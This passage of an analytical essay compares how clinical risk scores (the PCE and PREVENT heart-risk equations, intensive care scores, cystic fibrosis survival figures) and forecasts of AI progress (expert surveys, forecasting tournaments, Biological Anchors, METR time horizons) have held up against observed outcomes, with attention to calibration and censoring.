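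*PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* (Lee, Onwuzurike et al., 2025) applied both models to 193,885 Californians who were not taking statins in 2013 and followed them for ten years.

| Predicted ten-year risk | PCE: predicted | PCE: observed | PREVENT: predicted | PREVENT: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| 5% to 7.5% | 6.2% | 3.6% | 6.1% | 5.2% |
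| 7.5% to 10% | 8.7% | 4.5% | 8.6% | 8.1% |
| 10% or more | 16.8% | 8.0% | 12.0% | 11.6% |

The PCE put about 40,000 people in its top risk group, compared with 9,080 in PREVENT's. In that group, the PCE predicted twice as many heart attacks and strokes as occurred. But the two models ranked people by risk about equally well, with c-statistics of 0.725 for the PCE and 0.723 for PREVENT, so ranking alone gave no reason to replace the PCE.

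Other comparisons gave similar results. *Evaluation and Comparison of the PREVENT and Pooled Cohort Equations* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues) examined a larger group from the same Californian health system. The PCE and the basic version of PREVENT had the same c-statistic, 0.741, but the PCE predicted 1.8 to 2.2 times the observed rates. *An Analysis of Calibration and Discrimination Among Multiple Cardiovascular Risk Scores* (DeFilippis, Young and colleagues, 2015) used a study that had enrolled people in six American communities between 2000 and 2002. The PCE overestimated risk by 86% in men and 67% in women. The ten years its predictions covered had already ended for these people when the equations came out in 2013, so the equations were out of date from the start.

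The evidence conflicts on whether this is because more people now take preventive drugs. Among people who never received a statin during Lee's study, 17.5% of PREVENT's top group had a heart attack or stroke, compared with the 12.1% predicted. Lee and colleagues conclude that PREVENT underestimates the risk for untreated people, and that the PCE estimates it more accurately.

However, their definition of treatment exaggerates that risk. A person counted as treated after a single statin prescription at any time before the end of follow-up, and follow-up ended at a heart attack or stroke. Someone who had a heart attack after one year therefore had only one year to get a prescription, while someone who stayed well had ten. This puts too many early heart attacks in the untreated group. DeFilippis and colleagues avoided the problem in one analysis by following people only until they started a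 cholesterol drug or had an operation to reopen a heart artery. The PCE's overestimate then became larger, so drugs are unlikely to be its main cause.

According to MDedge's *Framingham based scores greatly overstate cardiovascular disease risk*, DeFilippis's team suspected instead that the risk factors themselves had changed in meaning. For example, the scores count smoking as yes or no. If smokers now smoke fewer cigarettes than they did decades ago, the old weight for smoking is too large.

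PREVENT's better calibration may not hold in other populations either. *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* (2026) tested the models on Chinese men, who had 35% fewer heart attacks and strokes than the PCE predicted and 29% more than PREVENT predicted.

The change of model affected treatment less than one might expect. American guidelines now use PREVENT and recommend treatment from a ten-year risk of 5% (Khan and Eaton, 2026, *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*), down from 7.5%. The share of people advised to take statins would fall only from 55.2% to 50.4%, because the lower threshold largely offset the lower predictions, according to calculations by Saldivar Murphy, Hershey and colleagues (2026, *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations*).

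### Intensive care scores

Intensive care units have repeatedly replaced their scoring systems. *Severity of illness scoring systems in the intensive care unit* (Keegan, Gajic and Afessa, 2011) describes three families of scores, one in its fourth version and two in their third. As patients and treatment changed, the older versions became less accurate in both ranking and calibration. The newest versions had c-statistics of 0.82 to 0.88 when they were introduced. When researchers tested one of them on 28,357 patients in Italy, it ranked the patients well but was poorly calibrated.

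Calibration matters because hospitals use the scores to grade themselves. They divide the number of deaths by the number the score predicted, and a ratio below 1 suggests better care than average. Suppose a score predicts that 20% of patients will die, but care has improved everywhere and the average death rate is now 15%. A hospital where 17% die gets a ratio of 0.85, which looks good even though its death rate is above average.

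The outcome can change as well. If hospitals start transferring very ill patients elsewhere sooner, fewer people die in the hospital, even if the total number of deaths stays the same. Keegan and colleagues cite a recommendation to count all deaths within 30 days for this reason. They suggest that scores may need updating every four years.

### Cystic fibrosis and today's death rates

The new heart guidelines also use PREVENT to predict risk over 30 years. Khan, Matsushita and colleagues (2023) report in *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association Predicting Risk of Cardiovascular Disease EVENTs* that the data used to build the equations ran from 1992 to 2017, so nobody had 30 years of follow-up. Follow-up averaged 4.8 years. The equations instead model risk at each age, so the last ten years of a 40-year-old's forecast are based on data from people who were already in their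 60s.

Published survival figures for cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs, use the same shortcut. Statisticians take the recent death rate at every age and calculate how long a newborn would live if those rates never changed. Suppose 0.5% of patients under 20 die each year, and 3% of older patients. About 90% of newborns would then reach 20, and half would reach 39. If a new drug halved both death rates, the calculated median age at death would jump from 39 to 62.

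Something similar happened in the United States. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, which runs the American patient registry, estimated median survival at 46 years for children born between 2015 and 2019. In October 2019, regulators approved a combination of three drugs that partly corrects the faulty protein behind the disease. For children born between 2019 and 2023, the foundation's estimate was 61 years. A child born in 2019 belongs to both groups, so the published estimate for that child rose by 15 years.

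The higher figure is not a forecast for that child either. Today's 40-year-olds with cystic fibrosis grew up without the new drugs, and many have badly scarred lungs. A child who starts treatment before the damage occurs will probably face a lower death rate at 40 than those adults do now. But the drugs might become less effective over decades, or cause harms that nobody has seen yet. A figure based on current death rates summarizes current care well, but it is a forecast only if one assumes that care will stay the same.

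### Limits to life expectancy

Forecasters have underestimated how long whole populations would live, the opposite of an overly hopeful doctor's mistake. *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (2002), by the demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel, collected published claims about the highest life expectancy any population could reach. In 1928, the American statistician Louis Dublin put the limit at 64.75 years. He had no figures for New Zealand, where women had already passed it. On average, a population exceeded the proposed limits within five years of their publication.

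Oeppen and Vaupel found that women's life expectancy in the leading country had risen by almost three months a year since 1840, from about 45 years to almost 85. A straight line would have predicted this far better than the experts' ideas about biology did. Trend models of AI also depend on a long-running trend continuing.

More recent work suggests that gains in life expectancy are slowing. In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (2025), Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas forecast how long people born between 1939 and 2000 in rich countries will live. In their forecasts, the gains from one birth year to the next are 37% to 52% smaller than for people born earlier in the century. Much of the earlier gain came from preventing deaths in early childhood, and so few young children now die in these countries that preventing more of those deaths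 would add little. Most of the people born in those years are still alive, and a large advance against the diseases of old age could prove the forecasts too low. But the paper gives a specific reason for the slowdown, rather than just claiming that humans have reached their limit.

### What recalibration can repair

When a model's probabilities have drifted, a statistician can often correct them without building a new model. She converts each predicted probability p back into a score, ln(p / (1 − p)), and adjusts it:

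new score = a + b × old score

The number a shifts everyone's risk up or down to correct for a change in the baseline. The slope b widens or narrows the differences between people's risks. When b is 1, only the baseline changes.

The PCE figures from California show why a correction may need both a shift and a slope. The next table treats each risk group as if it were one person with the group's average risk. The first correction uses only a shift (a = −0.67), chosen to give the right total number of heart attacks and strokes. The second uses both (a = −1.2, b = 0.78).

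| Original prediction | Observed | Shift only | Shift and slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| 6.2% | 3.6% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| 8.7% | 4.5% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 16.8% | 8.0% | 9.4% | 8.0% |

The shift removes most of the error but leaves the lowest risks too low and the highest too high. Adding the slope brings every group within about 0.1 percentage points of the observed rate. (The correction comes from the same people it is tested on, so it would do less well on others.)

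This works because the PCE still ranked people reasonably well. Recalibration can't fix weights that are wrong relative to one another, because it treats any two people with the same score alike. *Clinical Implications of Revised Pooled Cohort Equations for Estimating Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* reports such an error, in which the PCE gave a third of eligible Black adults a risk about 2.5 times that of white adults with otherwise identical risk factors. Applying the same shift and slope to everyone would have left that gap in place, so the researchers re-estimated the equations with newer data.

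Recalibration also needs outcomes, which arrive late for long forecasts. Intensive care doctors know within weeks which patients have died, so they can correct a score while the patients and treatments are still much the same. Lee and colleagues had to wait until the end of 2023 to check predictions for people assessed in 2013. A doctor who uses those results to correct a prediction for a patient in 2026 is predicting events up to 2036 with the error measured over a decade that has already ended. If prevention keeps improving, the corrected risks will again be too high.

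A statistician can shorten the wait by using early results, as PREVENT used data from people followed for less than ten years. She then has to assume that these people's later years will go like those of people who are older now. New treatments can make that assumption wrong, as they did for cystic fibrosis.

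## How expert forecasts of AI have fared

Scoring forecasts of AI requires the same wait for outcomes. Grace and colleagues closed their first survey of AI researchers in June 2016, so even its ten-year forecasts could not be scored until mid-2026. The median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2061. For now, the experts can be scored only on smaller milestones with shorter deadlines.

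### What AI researchers have predicted

Grace has led the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The first two rounds went to people who had recently published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences, and the 2023 round expanded this to six conferences and journals.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 10% chance of all tasks | 50% chance of all tasks | 50% chance of all occupations |
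|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | about 740 | 17% | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for all tasks hardly moved in six years, then came 13 years closer in little more than one, during which ChatGPT was released. Dates from other surveys have been no steadier. Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future progress in artificial intelligence* and got a median of 2040, though for a machine that only had to match a typical human in most professions. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) resurveyed people in 2019 who had answered the 2016 survey. That group's combined forecast had slipped from 2062 to 2076, while researchers surveyed for the first time gave 2060.

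The 2023 survey's response rate was low, as is normal for surveys of its size, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports no sign that this distorted the results much. But people in industry were only 61% as likely as the average researcher to reply. Companies build the leading AI systems, so the survey may have missed some of the people best placed to predict progress.

In 2023, forecasts still depended on how the question was worded. Respondents who were asked for the year by which machines had a 50% chance of doing all tasks put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who were asked for the chance by fixed dates implied it was 34 years away.

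The gap between the forecasts for all tasks and all occupations is even larger. The date for occupations is about 70 years later, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace's team has no firm explanation. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after several about particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have made respondents think harder about the obstacles.

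Wording can enormously change people's estimates for very unlikely events. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes an experiment in which people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered as "1 in X" and were given some other rare events for comparison.

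Turning the survey answers into a single date takes further judgement. The analysts fit a curve to the three points each respondent gives, then average the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 survey and treats both steps as choices that could reasonably have been made differently.

### The 2016 milestones

Enough of the surveys' 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or winning at poker, have been reached to check some of the forecasts. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander compared the 2016 survey's median forecasts with what AI could do by 2023. He found that six milestones came earlier than predicted and six came later, while one, writing high-school history essays, came in 2023 as predicted. Only one milestone fell outside the experts' stated range. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat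 the best humans at the video game Angry Birds by 2023, and it had not.

Alexander warns that dating these achievements is subjective, and his tables show it. The first lists 11 milestones as reached, but a later one leaves out two of them, transcribing accented speech and building a 3D model from a video. The first table also suggests that slightly more milestones were late than he counted. Six came early, two came on time, three came up to a year late, and five others were overdue.

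It is fairer to group the cases by what was predicted, as with the Chicago doctors, than to count early and late arrivals. The next table groups them this way, and its last column shows how many should have arrived by 2023, calculated by assuming that each median was right and each hazard constant.

| Median date given in 2016 | Milestones | Reached by 2023 | Expected by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2023 | 11 | 5 | 7 |
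| 2024 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2026 | 15 | 4 or 6 | 6 |
| 2036 or later | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 32 | 9 or 11 | 14 |

By this test, the 2016 panel expected slightly too much too soon. Bad luck could easily explain the shortfall if 11 milestones had arrived, but it would be a less plausible explanation if only nine had.

The panel was less good at putting the milestones in order. Its c-statistic, calculated from the same table, is 0.62, or 0.68 without the two doubtful milestones. Clinicians judging six-month survival reached 0.74 to 0.78. The researchers' strengths and weaknesses were therefore the reverse of the doctors', since they got the general pace about right but had only a rough idea of the order.

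### Why the 2022 survey spoils the picture

Alexander was impressed by the 2016 panel until he looked at AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which put almost the same questions to similar researchers. By the time he wrote, a year later, nine of the 32 milestones had been reached, all of them earlier than the 2022 panel had predicted.

AI had already reached three of the nine milestones when the survey went out. A program called Pluribus had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, but the panel's median forecast for that milestone was 2027. The median for each of the other two, reached in 2021, was 2025. Perhaps respondents assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do. To test this explanation, Alexander looked at five milestones that AI had not yet reached when the panel made its forecasts. ChatGPT reached them about three months after the survey closed.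 The panel's medians had put those five between four and ten years away, much the same as for everything else.

He thinks the researchers were mostly choosing a number of years that sounded reasonable. Platt's law is an old observation that forecasts of human-level AI always put it about 30 years away. In the six years between the surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone slipped by three years, about half as much as it would have if the panels had kept predicting the same number of years ahead. If he is right, the 2016 panel was lucky to be correct that AI would write school essays in about seven years, since researchers might have given that answer in any year.

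A forecaster can sometimes be right to keep predicting that an event is the same number of years away. If a patient's risk of dying is constant and her median survival is six months, then if she is still alive after six months, her median survival is six more. A forecaster who has learned only that the event hasn't happened yet should push the date back. But AI researchers had six years of progress to learn from, and if the 2016 dates were roughly right, later forecasters should have kept them.

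The experts also did poorly at predicting the order in which milestones would be reached. Alexander puts the correlation between the predicted and actual order at 0.1 to 0.2, compared with 0.60 for the doctors in Glare and colleagues' review. Without the three milestones that had already been reached, the 2022 panel's c-statistic is 0.57, not much better than guessing. Nearly half the median forecasts were 2027, which left little order to score.

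The early arrivals are weaker evidence against the panel than they look. Given the panel's medians and constant hazards, three or four of the 29 milestones still ahead at the time of the survey should have arrived within a year, and six did. If the milestones were independent, six or more would arrive by luck about one time in eight, but they weren't independent, because a single product accounted for five of the six. The three milestones that had already happened before the survey are stronger evidence against the panel, because luck played no part. Respondents either didn't know the state of their own field or weren't thinking hard about the question.

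### Milestones that are still pending

Alexander also found that eight of the nine milestones had arrived before the date by which the panel gave them a 10% chance of arriving. Anyone who scores a forecast soon after it was made will find something like this, even if the forecast was good. Under a constant hazard with a median of five years, the 10% date is nine months away, so every milestone that arrives in the first nine months will be earlier than its 10% date.

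Suppose a perfectly calibrated panel forecasts 100 AI milestones, each with a median arrival time of ten years and the same chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't already. After three years, about 19 have arrived, all at least seven years before their medians, and none of the other 81 can be late until year ten. A critic who scored only the arrivals would count all 19 as errors in the same direction and conclude that the panel badly underestimated AI. After 30 years, with 87 or 88 milestones reached and the rest long overdue, nearly all of the apparent bias would be gone.

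The pending milestones are censored. Leaving them out makes AI forecasters look too cautious, whereas leaving out surviving patients made doctors look too optimistic. To avoid this bias, the scorer has to compare the number of milestones reached by a given date with the number the forecast implied for that date, as in the table of 2016 milestones.

In *167 Years, Then a Week*, Herbst (2026) adds up how long mathematicians and other scientists had been waiting for answers that AI produced or claimed within 19 months, and gets 26,000 years. This total leaves out the problems that AI did not solve, so it isn't enough alone to judge a forecast.

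### The Riemann hypothesis

One milestone in the 2023 survey was solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human help. The median forecast was 27 years, the longest for any task on the list. In November 2026, about three years after the survey, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

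If the median was right and the hazard constant, the chance of an arrival within three years was

1 − 2^(−3/27) = 7.4%

A 7% chance is low, but a survey with 39 tasks should produce a few such events. If the true median had been nine years rather than the survey's longer estimate, the chance would have been 20.6%, or 2.8 times as high. Someone who had thought the two medians equally likely should now give the nine-year median a probability of about 74%, which is a moderate shift but not enough to settle which is right.

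Several early arrivals would be stronger evidence than one. Suppose three of ten independent milestones, each with a median of 27 years, arrived within three years. If the 27-year medians were right, three or more would arrive that early only about 3% of the time, and the evidence would favour the nine-year median by seven to one. A scorer who ignored the seven milestones still pending would multiply only the three factors of 2.8, one for each arrival, and get odds of 22 to one, about three times too strong.

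Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had already solved a Millennium Prize problem in September, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, so the milestone was reached two months before the Riemann proof. On 6 October, OpenAI released solutions to more than a hundred other open problems. One mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) wrote that he had thought one of the results "complete science fiction". *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft plan for Dutch mathematics by Brune and van Erven (2026), says that AI now produces research-level proofs at a pace that would have seemed implausible a few years ago.

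These hundreds of solutions are not independent tests of the forecasters. Much of the work came from a few systems within a few months, and a model that can solve one such problem can probably solve others, just as ChatGPT passed five milestones at once. But the solutions do show that AI's success was more than a single lucky proof. The surveys had expected this kind of ability to arrive much later. The 2016 panel's median date for AI proving theorems fit for the top journals was 2066, and the 2022 panel's was 2037.

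Researchers still expected the result to be decades away when it was less than two years off. Todd reports that the median forecast for solving a famous open problem was about 2054 in the December 2024 survey, which had more than 1,000 respondents, up from 2050 a year earlier. Todd himself, who expected faster progress than most, had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

After an event like this, people easily persuade themselves that they expected it. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that 20 years ago even his sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium problems. He complains that people now say nobody ever doubted this would happen, and pick a new test. Dated numerical forecasts, even crude ones, prevent that.

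### Tournaments, panels and yearly surveys

Forecasts with near deadlines avoid much of the censoring problem, since each one has an answer by a known date. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of forecasting world events, for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The institute's later accuracy report shows that the AI specialists had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at about 9%, and the superforecasters at about 2%. Across all the questions settled by the time of the report, the two groups were about equally accurate.

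The institute now runs a larger project, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Since June 2025 it has regularly surveyed computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, while Grace's 2023 survey typically took 16 minutes.

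Todd is on the panel and has compared some of its forecasts with events up to October 2026:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% (Todd; most said less) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% (Todd; well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working hours | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
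| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

In all four, AI progressed faster than forecast. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

Todd's comparison has a milder form of the censoring problem. By October, a forecast for December can already have proved too low but not too high. His own revenue forecast of $225 billion may still prove too high. But the scores on the two tests are so far above the forecasts that no result in the last few weeks of the year could make those forecasts correct. He also gives a reason for the error that applies to more than one question. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something between the old trend and the new one,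 and the new one continued.

Another group did better over a single year. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which 421 people predicted, around the start of 2025, how AI would perform by the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was mostly right for tests related to AI research. Many respondents were young people working in AI. Half of the respondents expected machines to reach human level by 2030, decades earlier than the median researcher in Grace's surveys predicted.

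Getting the 2025 questions right earns respondents' long-range forecasts some extra weight, but respondents could do so by assuming that recent trends would continue for 12 months. Similarly, a doctor who correctly predicts which patients will survive the month has not shown that she can predict survival over the next ten years. The survey also stayed open until 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, before it closed, so some respondents knew more than others.

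In *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happens, a 50% chance that it happens by 2050. Together, these answers put the chance by 2050 at 40% (80% × 50%), so 2050 should not be read as the date by which AGI is as likely as not.

An earlier question caused more confusion. The panel's first report gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but critics noticed that panellists had estimated what share of the panel would choose that description. If every panellist were certain that exactly 23% would choose it, they would see no chance of a majority doing so. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that the institute has since corrected the wording.

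### Forecasts of what AI will do for people

Experts have been too slow about what AI can do. For its effects on work and the economy, the errors run in both directions.

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how AI affected programmers' speed in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Economists forecast a cut of 39%, and machine-learning experts forecast 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards, the programmers still believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

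They had just done the work themselves and still got the direction wrong, so a lack of feedback can't fully explain why such forecasts fail. The feedback has to come from measurement, because someone who uses AI on a task never sees how long it would have taken without it, just as a doctor who gives a treatment never sees how the patient would have done without it.

In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited programmers saved about 4%. But many programmers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial probably left out the tasks on which AI helped most, much as the City of Hope comparison left out the patients who were most obviously dying. The original forecast of a 24% saving lies within the new margin of error for the first group,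 so the programmers may have been right about the size of the saving but expected it too soon.

Use of AI at work has grown somewhat faster than expected. According to Todd, most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the panel's median forecast for 2030 was 18% of working hours, up from about 4% in November 2024. At a steady rate of growth, the share would have passed 5% by the end of 2025. The forecasters' long-range forecast therefore fitted the data better than their short-range one, which implied almost no growth for a year.

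Most forecasters also expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees there has been none. They were right, but this shows little forecasting skill. Predicting no visible change would have been correct for nearly every technology in its first few years, so its skill score would be close to zero.

### Predictions that came too soon

Some well-known predictions have instead overestimated AI progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 public forecasts and had settled five of them by September. The only correct one was that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad. The other four were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025, join the workforce as agents that year, and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

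Company leaders, who have a commercial interest in bold predictions, made several of these. Todd finds that, as a group, the leaders were only slightly too early. When they said something would happen within six months, it usually took between six and 18. The scenario *AI 2027*, which describes very fast progress, also predicted events too early. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace they had described, and later raised this estimate to about 75%.

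Comparing the ledger's 20% success rate with the early arrivals in mathematics can't show whether bold or cautious forecasters are better. A prediction that something will happen by 2025 can be checked in January 2026, but a prediction that it will happen in 2054 can be proved wrong before then only if the event comes early. The known outcomes therefore include every bold forecast whose date has passed without the event, but only those cautious forecasts whose dates were too late. If an event predicted for 2054 takes until 2090 or never comes, that error won't be counted for decades.

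## How model-based forecasts of AI have fared

The dates in *AI 2027* came partly from a mathematical model. The SUPPORT researchers could fit their prognostic model to thousands of patients whose outcomes they knew, but AI modellers have no past arrivals of AGI to fit theirs to. Instead, they pick a level of computing power or skill that should be enough for the milestone and extend a trend until it reaches that level. New data can show within a year or two that the trend was wrong, long before anyone can check the forecast date.

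### Biological Anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, published the Biological Anchors model in 2020. It counts the arithmetic steps, or FLOPs, that go into training an AI system. GPT-3, the most advanced system at the time, had taken about 10²³. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains the calculation, which has three steps:

1. Estimate how many FLOPs it would take to train AGI. Cotra used a weighted average of several guesses, which she called anchors. One assumed that AGI would need about as much computing capacity as a human brain.
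2. Estimate how fast "effective compute" grows. This is the yearly growth in computing power multiplied by the yearly growth in how efficiently algorithms use it.
3. Work out when supply catches up with the requirement:

years = log(FLOPs required / FLOPs available) / log(yearly growth)

Many critics attacked the anchors. One anchor, 10⁴⁵ FLOPs, was an estimate of all the computation done by animal brains throughout evolution. But the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible one hardly changes the result.

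The model's error was in its growth rate, which was too low. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, as did Davidson in a 2023 version of the model. In 2025, John Crox checked this against Epoch AI's data for the years since 2020 and found growth of 10.7-fold a year. Computing power alone had grown 3.6-fold a year, as fast as Cotra had expected computing power and algorithmic efficiency to grow combined. Algorithms had become three times as efficient each year, compared with her estimate of 1.3 times.

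The next table shows how much each error matters. It assumes constant growth and a requirement 12 orders of magnitude above the 2020 level, roughly the distance Astral Codex Ten gives. The real model is more complicated, so its dates differ.

| Inputs | Growth per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| As expected in 2020 | 3.6-fold | 21.6 | 2042 |
| Computing power corrected | 4.7-fold | 17.9 | 2038 |
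| Algorithms corrected | 8.3-fold | 13.1 | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 11.7 | 2032 |

Davidson's version of Cotra's model adds the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. With Epoch AI's growth figures, it shifts in much the same way, to 2030.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper about image recognition. It found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a system from 2012, had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year. She then lowered the figure, reasoning that researchers can aim directly at a narrow test but not at AGI. Later research found that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet was an easy task. The figure she started from was therefore already too low, and her adjustment made the error larger.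 She had acknowledged spending less time on this input than on any other.

Crox's comparison was a fair test of the forecast's inputs, because the data came later, but it did not test the predicted date. The corrected median of 2030 agrees with what many forecasters now believe, but they have seen the same data, so their agreement is not independent evidence for that date.

Cotra's model gave a distribution of dates, but it left less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as the typical forecaster now expects. This is probably because she used single values instead of ranges for the growth of algorithmic efficiency and the fall in computing prices, as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, had pointed out. As the table shows, a range for algorithms from 1.3 to 3 would have spread the dates over almost nine years.

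Another critic, Eliezer Yudkowsky, distrusted the whole approach because he expected a new method of building AI to make the calculation irrelevant. No such method has appeared, and progress has mostly followed effective compute, as Cotra assumed. But he was right that her date was too late. By 2022, Cotra had moved her median to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, according to a collection of forecasts by the research group Convergence Analysis.

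### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR's trend starts from performance instead of computing power. METR takes a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. For each AI model, it then fits the same kind of curve as in the invented model for death within a month, here for the chance of success on a task:

score = a − b × log(human time)

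The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long the task takes a person, at which an AI's chance of success falls to 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. The AI's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Of the tasks that take a person between one and a half and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

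METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) introduced the time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks AI models can complete. The best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR fitted an exponential trend, which projects a date for any chosen task length but gives no probability for a milestone such as AGI.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about one hour. If the trend of one doubling every seven months had continued, the best model a year later would have reached a little over three hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. Growth still appeared exponential, but about twice as fast as the long-run trend.

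METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had already revised the estimates in January. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed others, and the trend changed with them.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly tests the new tasks, because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

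Other checks suggest that the doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human task times. A consistent error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time.

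However, a doubling may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the growth from GPT-4, at under four minutes, to the first one-hour models look more impressive than it was. It can't account for the jump from one hour to 12, which lies entirely above the two-to-30-minute range.

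The measure is now running out of hard tasks. In April 2026, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used benchmark scores to predict a horizon of 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos before METR had tested it. When METR added an early version of the model in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The result was too uncertain to show whether Donahue's prediction was right. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

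### Several doublings away

A forecast based on exponential growth multiplies any error in the doubling time:

time to the milestone = number of doublings × doubling time

Suppose the milestone is a 50% horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. Reaching it from the February 2026 horizon of 12 hours takes 7.4 doublings, so each extra day in the doubling time delays the milestone by more than a week. The next table uses METR's estimates, including the limits of its confidence interval for the trend since 2023.

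| Doubling time | Source | Date of a one-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | trend since 2024 | November 2027 |
| 107 days | since 2023, lower limit | April 2028 |
| 131 days | since 2023 | September 2028 |
| 161 days | since 2023, upper limit | May 2029 |
| 196 days | since 2019 | January 2030 |

An error in the starting level matters much less. If every horizon were 2.3 times too long, the date in the middle row would move from September 2028 to March 2029.

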